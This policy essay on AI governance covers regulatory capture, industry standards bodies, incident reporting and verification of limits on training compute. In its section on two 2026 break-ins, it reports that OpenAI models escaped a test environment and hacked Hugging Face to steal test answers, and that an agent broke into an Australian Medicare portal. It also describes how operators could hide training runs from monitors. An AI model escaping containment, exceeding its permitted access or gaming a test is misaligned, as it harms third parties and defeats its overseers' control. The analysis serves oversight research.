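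Developers also know things about their models that outsiders cannot discover without their help. A single body could demand the same data from every company and compare the answers. If each institute negotiates its own access, a company can give the most access to whichever one asks the easiest questions. But several institutes can share what a company told them and catch it giving different accounts, whereas a central body that believes a false report has nobody to correct it.

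Small institutes are especially fragile because experts are scarce. Suppose 200 people outside the AI companies can run the hardest tests. If one body employs all of them and a company hires away ten, the body loses 5% of its experts. If ten institutes employ 20 each and the company hires all ten from one institute, that institute loses half. But when a central body is the only employer, an expert who thinks it is going easy on a company may keep quiet because they have nowhere else to work.

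Controlling the agenda is the least visible way to capture an institution. A company that persuades a single central body to ignore a risk keeps it off the agenda everywhere, whereas if there are several bodies, another can take it up.

### What capture costs and what it buys

Capturing a central body is worth more than capturing a smaller one, but the smaller one may be cheaper to capture. Suppose a company would have to spend $500 million to capture a central body or $150 million to capture each of five national authorities, and that lenient treatment everywhere is worth $600 million. Capturing the central body would then be worthwhile. If each national authority controls access only to its own market, and the markets are equal, capturing one would be worth $120 million, which is less than it costs.

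The result changes if the company wants to publish a model's weights and needs only one country's permission. It can then gain the whole $600 million by spending $150 million to capture one authority. If a release needs several approvals, capturing enough of the five authorities costs more than capturing the central body only when at least four must agree, since capturing three would cost $450 million.

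Capturing a real regulator has no fixed price, and these figures probably overstate the cost of capturing several, because a company that has paid for one persuasive study can send it to all five authorities. The extra lobbying that several bodies require is therefore not enough to keep them safe from capture. Their main protection is that no single body can give the company everything it wants.

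### The standards body planned by three companies

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organization to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. He expected industry to provide most of the money so that the organization could afford enough computing power and attract the best technical staff, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

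OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other leading companies on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain undefined, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By early December, no reliable source had reported a launch.

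The comparison with FINRA is weak without government oversight. US law generally requires brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The three AI companies had originally wanted federal oversight too. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still described it as possible that the industry and the administration would agree on a FINRA-style regulator.

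That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to The Information, as relayed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. If these accounts are right, some companies helped keep the government out of the body, and others will now write its rules.

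Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American firms of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected in particular to Anthropic's Dario Amodei asking the government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he described a few Silicon Valley companies trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the leading companies wanted everyone behind them to slow down so they could stay ahead.

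The companies argue that they face a prisoners' dilemma, because a developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies should coordinate so that they had enough time to develop the technology safely. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, so such an agreement could well need an exemption.

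Both arguments can be right. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on each model, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. The rule would protect the larger company from competition even if that company's founders cared only about safety.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities could solve much of this problem, because it would exempt small companies with harmless models. The planned body would reportedly leave out Meta and many open-source developers at first and include them if their models became capable enough. But the body would set the threshold itself, so its founders could place it just above or just below a competitor's model.

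Gomez also has a commercial interest in this dispute, though he does not seem to object to safety rules as such. In November, Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promised to allow some independent testing and give early warning of danger. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

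The search for leaders shows why independence is difficult. 李 lists Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser, though the working group may not have approached him. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing centre. These connections do not mean that he would favour OpenAI, but a rule against them would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

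### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* describes four layers of control in the one-page text:

- internal controls on models during training and use;
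- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no offence, penalty or new government power to block a model. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some of the companies had already promised or taken several of these steps. The text does allow for turning the steps into law later, and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

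The signatories later agreed, at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. These commitments are easier to check than the original text, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, who may lose the client by writing a damning report.

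The government has a conflict of interest too. The task force that deals with the companies is under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its job is to keep America ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Officials responsible for the success of American AI companies may be reluctant to publicize those companies' failures.

Governments can also influence audits through the choice of auditor. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and many of its supporters favour slower AI development. The worry has some basis, because evaluators who share an outlook may share its mistakes. But a government that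 excludes evaluators for their opinions can end up determining what the audits find. It would be fairer to publish the test methods and let evaluators with different views repeat the tests.

Australia's response shows the value of having a second authority. On 10 November, the government announced plans for mandatory safety and security rules, a new regulator and "significant penalties" for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, it released the recommendations of a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. American companies had obtained self-regulation in Washington, but Australia could still pursue mandatory rules. Those rules are still proposals, and companies will have a chance to weaken them during consultation.

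### Chesterman's argument about power

Chesterman argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power. A few firms in a few countries control computing power, cloud services and the development of frontier models. Large parts of the economy now depend on these firms' success, so a government that restrains them may also hurt itself. He finds the same imbalance in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which states committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

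Because only a few states have coercive tools such as chip export controls, capture by governments is at least as serious a danger as capture by companies. If a central body relied on the United States to cut off the chip supply of anyone who broke its rules, it would hesitate to accuse an American company. The US government has in any case rejected global control of AI.

This is a strong objection to any proposal that lists a body's powers without explaining why the strongest governments would let it use them. It also applies to fragmented institutions. In mid-2026 the US government's pre-release checks of frontier models were voluntary and its testing process was classified, so outsiders could not tell whether the checks were strict.

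I do not think this makes design unimportant. If a fee is compulsory, a company can't threaten to stop paying it, even though the company is as rich as before. It is harder to explain why powerful companies would accept such a fee. Chesterman observes that they tend to support regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. The dispute over the standards body is a partial exception, since three large companies had sought federal oversight while two others opposed it. When companies disagree, a government has potential allies that it would not have if the whole industry wanted the same thing.

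### Could the central body itself become dangerous?

A body strong enough to stop a reckless developer could do great harm under the wrong leaders, and the extent of the harm would depend on what the body controls. If it can only refuse permission for a release, its leaders could block a favoured company's competitors. If it also stores the most capable models or runs the only laboratory allowed to build them, whoever captured it could use those models. A joint safety laboratory with exceptional computing power would therefore need stricter safeguards than a body that sets standards.

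Inspection can be misused too. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An AI inspector could pass one company's methods to another, or help a state steal a model's weights.

The simplest protection against capture is a narrow mandate. About 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Companies and states would have less reason to capture such a body than one that owned the systems. But a narrow mandate also limits the good the body can do, and if it needs to halt a dangerous training run, it will need other safeguards.

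One safeguard against capture is divided voting, which requires separate majorities in different groups of members. Suppose a body has 40 member states, four of which have frontier developers, and each group votes separately. A government that won over all 36 of the others would still need three of the four. But any two of the four could block an order to stop a dangerous system. The body could instead let its director issue a stop order immediately, which would lapse after 30 days unless both groups confirmed it. A captured director could still use such an order to keep a competitor out of the market for 30 days, but not for years.

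Judicial review would let a company or state ask a court whether the body had exceeded its mandate. A stop order should probably remain in force during the case, since a company can recover from a delay more easily than the world can recover from a catastrophe. The judges would need access to secret evidence and enough technical help to understand it. States can also disable a court by blocking the appointment of judges. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear new appeals by December 2019.

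Rotating inspectors among companies makes it harder for them to form loyalties or win a future job by being lenient. But inspectors must then learn a new company's systems each time they move, and they could carry secrets from one company to the next. Banning former inspectors from working for inspected companies for two years would address the problem of future jobs more directly, though good candidates might then refuse to become inspectors.

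Sunset clauses limit how long a captured body can last, but they also create an opportunity for capture. As the renewal deadline approaches, a state with large AI companies can offer its vote for renewal in exchange for lenient treatment of those companies. Members could reduce this pressure by letting different powers expire in different years, so that no single vote threatens the whole institution.

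## How gaps and choice of venue can weaken rules

A company that cannot capture a regulator may still be able to avoid it. The company can do risky work in a country with no rule against it, or in a form that existing rules don't cover. It can also warn a government that strict rules will drive the work abroad.

Critics of fragmentation have three different harms in mind:

- **Gaps in coverage.** No rule applies to the place or the activity.
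- **Unowned duties.** Several institutions deal with a problem, but none of them has to do a particular job, such as warning the victims of an incident.
- **Competition.** Governments weaken their rules because they expect other governments to have weaker ones.

Lawmakers can close a gap by extending a rule, and they can give a named office any duty that no one holds. Competition between governments is harder to fix, because each has a reason to keep its own rules weak.

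### Which states take part

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted how many states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

| Initiatives joined | Number of states |
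|---|---|
| All seven | 7 |
| Four to six | 14 |
| One to three | 54 |
| None | 118 |

Of the 118 states in the last row, 48 are in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. All 29 members of the UN's Western group had joined at least one initiative.

The figure of seven is less striking than it looks because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no state outside the G7 could have joined. The figure of 118 is more informative, though the count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. Joining an initiative also doesn't mean that a state has rules on AI. The United States had joined all seven, but Mission Local points out that it still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

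Small states struggle to attend many forums. Suppose ten bodies each hold two one-week meetings a year, and one official needs another week to prepare for each meeting. Attending everything would take 40 weeks, nearly all of that official's working year. A government with 50 AI specialists can spare one far more easily than a government with two. The UN advisory body proposed holding its policy dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, which would at least save some travel.

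Poorer states do attend some technical meetings. In June 2026, countries that the World Bank supports sent 29 of the 42 national delegations to a meeting on security standards, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the group that met.

Few if any of the 118 states have a frontier developer, so their absence does little to weaken containment today. Other countries' AI systems can still harm them, and two incidents in 2026 show that a victim may be slow to find out.

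### Who learned of the two break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

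*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs most of the first sequence from a talk by OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the second from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Event in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its models' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
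| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realized only then that its own models had carried out the attack.

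California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An emergency office official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI says it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 did not require it to.

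The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. These duties begin once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that it never released, but it also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it distinguished from the pre-release model. It is therefore unclear whether the EU duty applied. OpenAI did file an EU report about a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there. The European Commission would not say when the report arrived.

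Australia waited much longer to hear from OpenAI than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but took another 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. It wrote at 2:42 am to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff found the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The agency that runs the portal had not contacted the institute when someone in the responsible minister's office texted that afternoon to ask whether it had.

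OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and a government review later found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the briefing for his minister said the breach had no regulatory implications, and the published documents mention no law that required OpenAI to notify Australia.

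A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote. But reports under California's law go to the state's emergency office, and reports under the EU's go to Brussels. Even if both laws had applied, neither would have required OpenAI to tell the government whose computers its agent had entered. An international reporting office could fill this gap by passing each report to the countries affected.

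Such an office would have removed only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. Faster international reporting would have helped with the remaining 29. After the email, another nine days passed before the news had reached all the relevant parts of the Australian government.

Fragmentation was also not the main reason that California's law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, since a central body with the same definitions would have had the same gap. State senator Scott Wiener wrote an earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the attack, though as its author he is not neutral.

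No institution was responsible for investigating, either. OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. In aviation, by contrast, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered may take part. Even UN bodies are unsure who is responsible for AI. A former OECD official reports in IPS Journal that many Security Council members used the council's September meeting on AI to warn against encroaching on other UN agencies.

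A developer can still be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging deficient safety procedures and misleading statements, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has. If companies can legally stay silent about incidents and disclosure invites lawsuits, the more open company puts itself at a disadvantage. Countries that choose stricter rules can face a similar disadvantage.

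### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their AI developers. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are lax, each gets 1, because the danger is greater. If only one is lax, it attracts the other's developers and gets 4, while the strict state gets 0 because it loses the business and remains exposed to the danger.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
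|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

State A gains 1 by choosing lax rules, whatever state B does. The same is true for B, so both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and a promise to be strict is worth little because each state gains by breaking it.

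Now suppose that a strict state shuts a lax state's AI products out of its market, which lowers the lax state's payoff from 4 to 2. A then does best by matching B. If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. Mutual strictness is now stable, but mutual laxity remains stable too. The states therefore need enough confidence in each other to reach a good agreement, but once they have reached it, neither gains by cheating.

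How much confidence depends on the penalty. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will be strict, and let c be the cost of exclusion. Strict rules give A an average of 3p, and lax rules give it (4 − c)p + (1 − p). Strict rules are therefore better when

p > 1/c.

With a penalty of 2, A will be strict only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be strict. With a penalty of 4, a probability above 25% is enough. Mutual laxity remains stable however large this penalty is, because a state incurs it only if the other state is strict.

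The penalty also makes it safer to go first. If A adopts strict rules that it cannot easily repeal, B does best by being strict too, and both get 3. In the original game, B would have stayed lax and A would have got 0. A cautious government could instead sign a treaty that takes effect only when both have ratified it.

Exclusion can hurt the state that imposes it, for example if its hospitals lose access to a useful model. If this lowers the strict state's payoff by 1, each state needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will be strict before being strict itself, instead of half. A state may also doubt that the other will carry out its threat of exclusion, and any actual proposal to restrict market access would face this difficulty.

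States also deal with each other repeatedly, so they might sustain strict rules without any market penalty. Suppose each threatens to stay lax forever if the other breaks the agreement. A state that breaks it gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the state values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat does not work if nobody notices the cheating, or if one year of lax rules gives a state a permanent lead in AI.

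### Evidence from outside AI

Corporate tax is probably the best example of a race to the bottom. The average rate written into national laws fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25%, as governments competed for investment. In 2021, countries agreed at the OECD on a minimum rate of 15%. The former OECD official says this effort unravelled when Donald Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States. But most governments still tax profits at rates well above zero.

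Adam Jaffe and colleagues, however, reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little sign that environmental rules had done much damage to manufacturers' competitiveness. For most factories, the cost of controlling pollution was small compared with wages and other costs. Some strict standards even spread to other places. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, manufacturers built cars to meet them, and other states copied the limits. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect.

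Companies can escape taxes more easily than car emissions standards. A company can move its profits on paper to a low-tax country and still sell to customers everywhere, but California's emissions standards apply to cars sold there even if they are built somewhere else.

Whether a company can avoid an AI rule by moving its laboratory abroad depends on what the rule covers. Moving does not help if a country requires a test before a company offers a model to its residents, but it may well help if the country regulates experiments inside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in internal testing and had not reached customers, so a rule tied to sales might not have covered them.

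Research can also move abroad. Chesterman cites American stem-cell science, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001, as a case of a government acting too early. The example shows that strict rules can make a country lose its lead in research. A race to weaken rules would also require other countries to loosen theirs in response, and the example does not show that they did.

### Companies and governments that pointed to rivals

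In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition clearly led Anthropic to weaken its commitment, but the competitors could be other American companies, which a US law could restrain all at once. The episode is therefore better evidence of a race between companies than of one between countries.

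An index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reports. These promises were voluntary, so each company could change its own without a regulator's approval.

Governments have made similar arguments. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT maker touts how AI benefits Californians amid safety concerns* (2025) reports that American technology companies lobbied against rules they said could hold them back in the AI race, and that the Trump administration published a plan to cut "red tape" in July 2025. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) argues that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. Chatham House blames competition between the United States and China for the standstill in global talks.

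These accounts make a race plausible, but they do not establish that lax rules abroad caused governments to weaken their own. A government that already dislikes regulation can cite China because the argument is popular. Other governments gave different reasons. When California's governor vetoed Wiener's first bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could create a false sense of security. Better evidence of a race would be a country that kept a rule while its rival kept a similar one, then relaxed it soon after the rival did.

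Some pressure since the Hugging Face attack has instead been toward stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a year after lobbying against the bill. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter requirements might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Wiener and two legislators from other states asked the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. In terms of the game, the legislators were trying to move the companies from mutual laxity to mutual strictness.

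### When venue choice and large markets raise standards

A government can also change venue to get stricter rules, as the campaign against landmines did when it left a deadlocked UN forum. The former OECD official gives two more examples of states that quickly created a new body instead of waiting for an old one. They created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering.

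The Financial Action Task Force started with a small group of governments, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become more cautious about dealing with them. A small group with strict AI rules could grow in a similar way if outsiders needed access to its members' markets. But countries that joined later would have had little say in the rules, and Chesterman doubts there is time for norms to spread this slowly.

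A large market can raise standards on its own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had signed nothing by January 2026. The signatures show that most of the large American developers preferred to cooperate with the EU, but not that they became more careful elsewhere.

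Sometimes a company cannot treat countries separately. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The US order therefore led to a shutdown that also affected users in other countries, whose governments had no say.

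A company will stay in a market with strict rules if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. It will follow the same rules in other countries if running two versions costs more than it saves. This is easily true of a required safety test, since the company has already paid for the test and can use the results everywhere. But if a rule requires a three-month wait before release, the company gains by not waiting in other countries, because it can sell the model there during those months. In 2024, Apple similarly launched new AI features in the United States but held them back from users in the EU, citing the bloc's competition rules.

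## What verifying limits on frontier AI requires

Governments that agree to limit AI need verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence on whether each party keeps to the limit. Without it, cheating could go unnoticed, and a threat to punish cheating would be useless. Anyone can check a limit on a product for sale by buying the product and testing it. A limit on training is harder to verify because a company can train a model without outsiders knowing.

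### From a declaration to a finding

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than a set number of computing operations to train a model. Verifying this takes five steps.

1. **Declaration.** Each country lists its large data centres, the AI chips in them and what the chips are doing.
2. **Monitoring.** Cameras and power meters record activity at the listed sites, and analysts search satellite images for unlisted ones.
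3. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, check them for tampering and examine training records.
4. **Analysis.** Technical staff compare this evidence with the declaration, rerun parts of the declared training and test the resulting models.
5. **Finding.** Somebody decides whether the evidence shows a violation. Penalties come later and may be another body's job.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four claims that the evidence has to support:

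- the developer trained its declared models in the way it describes;
- those models and the training behind them follow the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large undeclared data centres exist.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government will hide a data centre and have about an 80% chance of avoiding detection.

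### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

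Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites and could not demand records, so governments could probably do better.

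Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Whether satellite images are good enough for verification depends on the limit. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach two possible limits, using the chip speed from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

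| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The higher limit is much easier to verify. A secret site with 1,000 chips, which satellite images could easily miss, would need more than three years to break it, but only 12 days to break the lower limit.

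This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 10²⁴ within about four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to combine many small clusters into one large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of verification to fail as limits come down.

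People working on an AI project can reveal violations that satellite images miss. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them could have reported a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, some meant to expose covert projects. But a government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team can shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

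### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are can count them and confirm their type. They then have to distinguish training from permitted work, such as running an existing model for its users.

A datacentre's power use gives some indication of whether it is training a model or serving users. During training, many chips work in step, so their power draw rises and falls at a regular frequency. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a single meter would record for a whole facility. In the model, training produces this regular signal and serving users does not. But an operator who knows about the meter has a reason to disguise the signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites electrical recordings from Nvidia chips in which training episodes are hidden inside work declared as serving, which is closer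 to what inspectors would face.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity. Power data alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

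Even software that is 95% accurate could flag more innocent jobs than secret training runs, because most computing jobs are innocent. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are secret training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the secret runs and 95% of the innocent jobs, it would flag nine or ten secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Narrowing 1,000 jobs to about 60 would still save inspectors a lot of work, but a flag alone would be poor evidence of a violation.

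Inspectors can also check whether all of a site's computing time is accounted for. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days. If sensors can account for this only to within 10%, the operator could hide 30,000 chip-days, which is enough for two training runs above 10²⁴ operations but less than 3% of what a run of 10²⁶ would need.

The operator might cover the missing time by inventing a training run. To check for this, inspectors can ask for the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages, then rerun randomly chosen segments on computers they trust. If the results roughly match, the record is probably genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fake records of training that never took place, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

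Tests of the finished model show whether it has a dangerous ability, but they do not prove that the developer has shown inspectors its best model. A chip feature called Confidential Computing is meant to let inspectors run a test without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy tools. The security of such features is still doubtful. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

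Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence. But a determined state could probably get around the chip features and sensors until engineers have developed them further and tried hard to break them. In the meantime, inspectors who cannot tell what a group of chips is doing can insist that the operator switch it off. Confirming that a chip is idle is much easier than confirming that it is doing permitted work, but the owner loses whatever the chip would have earned.

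### Four ways to organise the inspectors

Nuclear agreements offer four models, which differ in who gathers the evidence and who judges it.

| Model | Who gathers the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Global inspectorate (IAEA) | The agency's own inspectors | The agency's board |
| Reciprocal inspection (New START) | Each rival's inspectors | Each rival government |
| Regional bodies (Euratom, the Brazilian-Argentine agency) | Inspectors from the region | The regional body, with the IAEA checking separately |
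| Shared data centre (the nuclear test-ban organization) | A common network of sensors | Each member government |

The IAEA compares nuclear material at civilian sites with what each state has declared. It uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, so even a global inspection agency depends on governments to tell it where to look. A state can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023.

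New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Inspectors of AI hardware could similarly pick a rack of chips and count them without seeing the model they were running. But such inspections work only while both rivals cooperate. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's only permitted extension ended in February 2026.

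Euratom's inspectors check civilian nuclear material throughout the EU. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, founded a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA's separate checks help reassure outsiders who might suspect neighbours of being lenient with each other. A regional body could inspect European data centres in the same way, but no regional body would cover both the United States and China.

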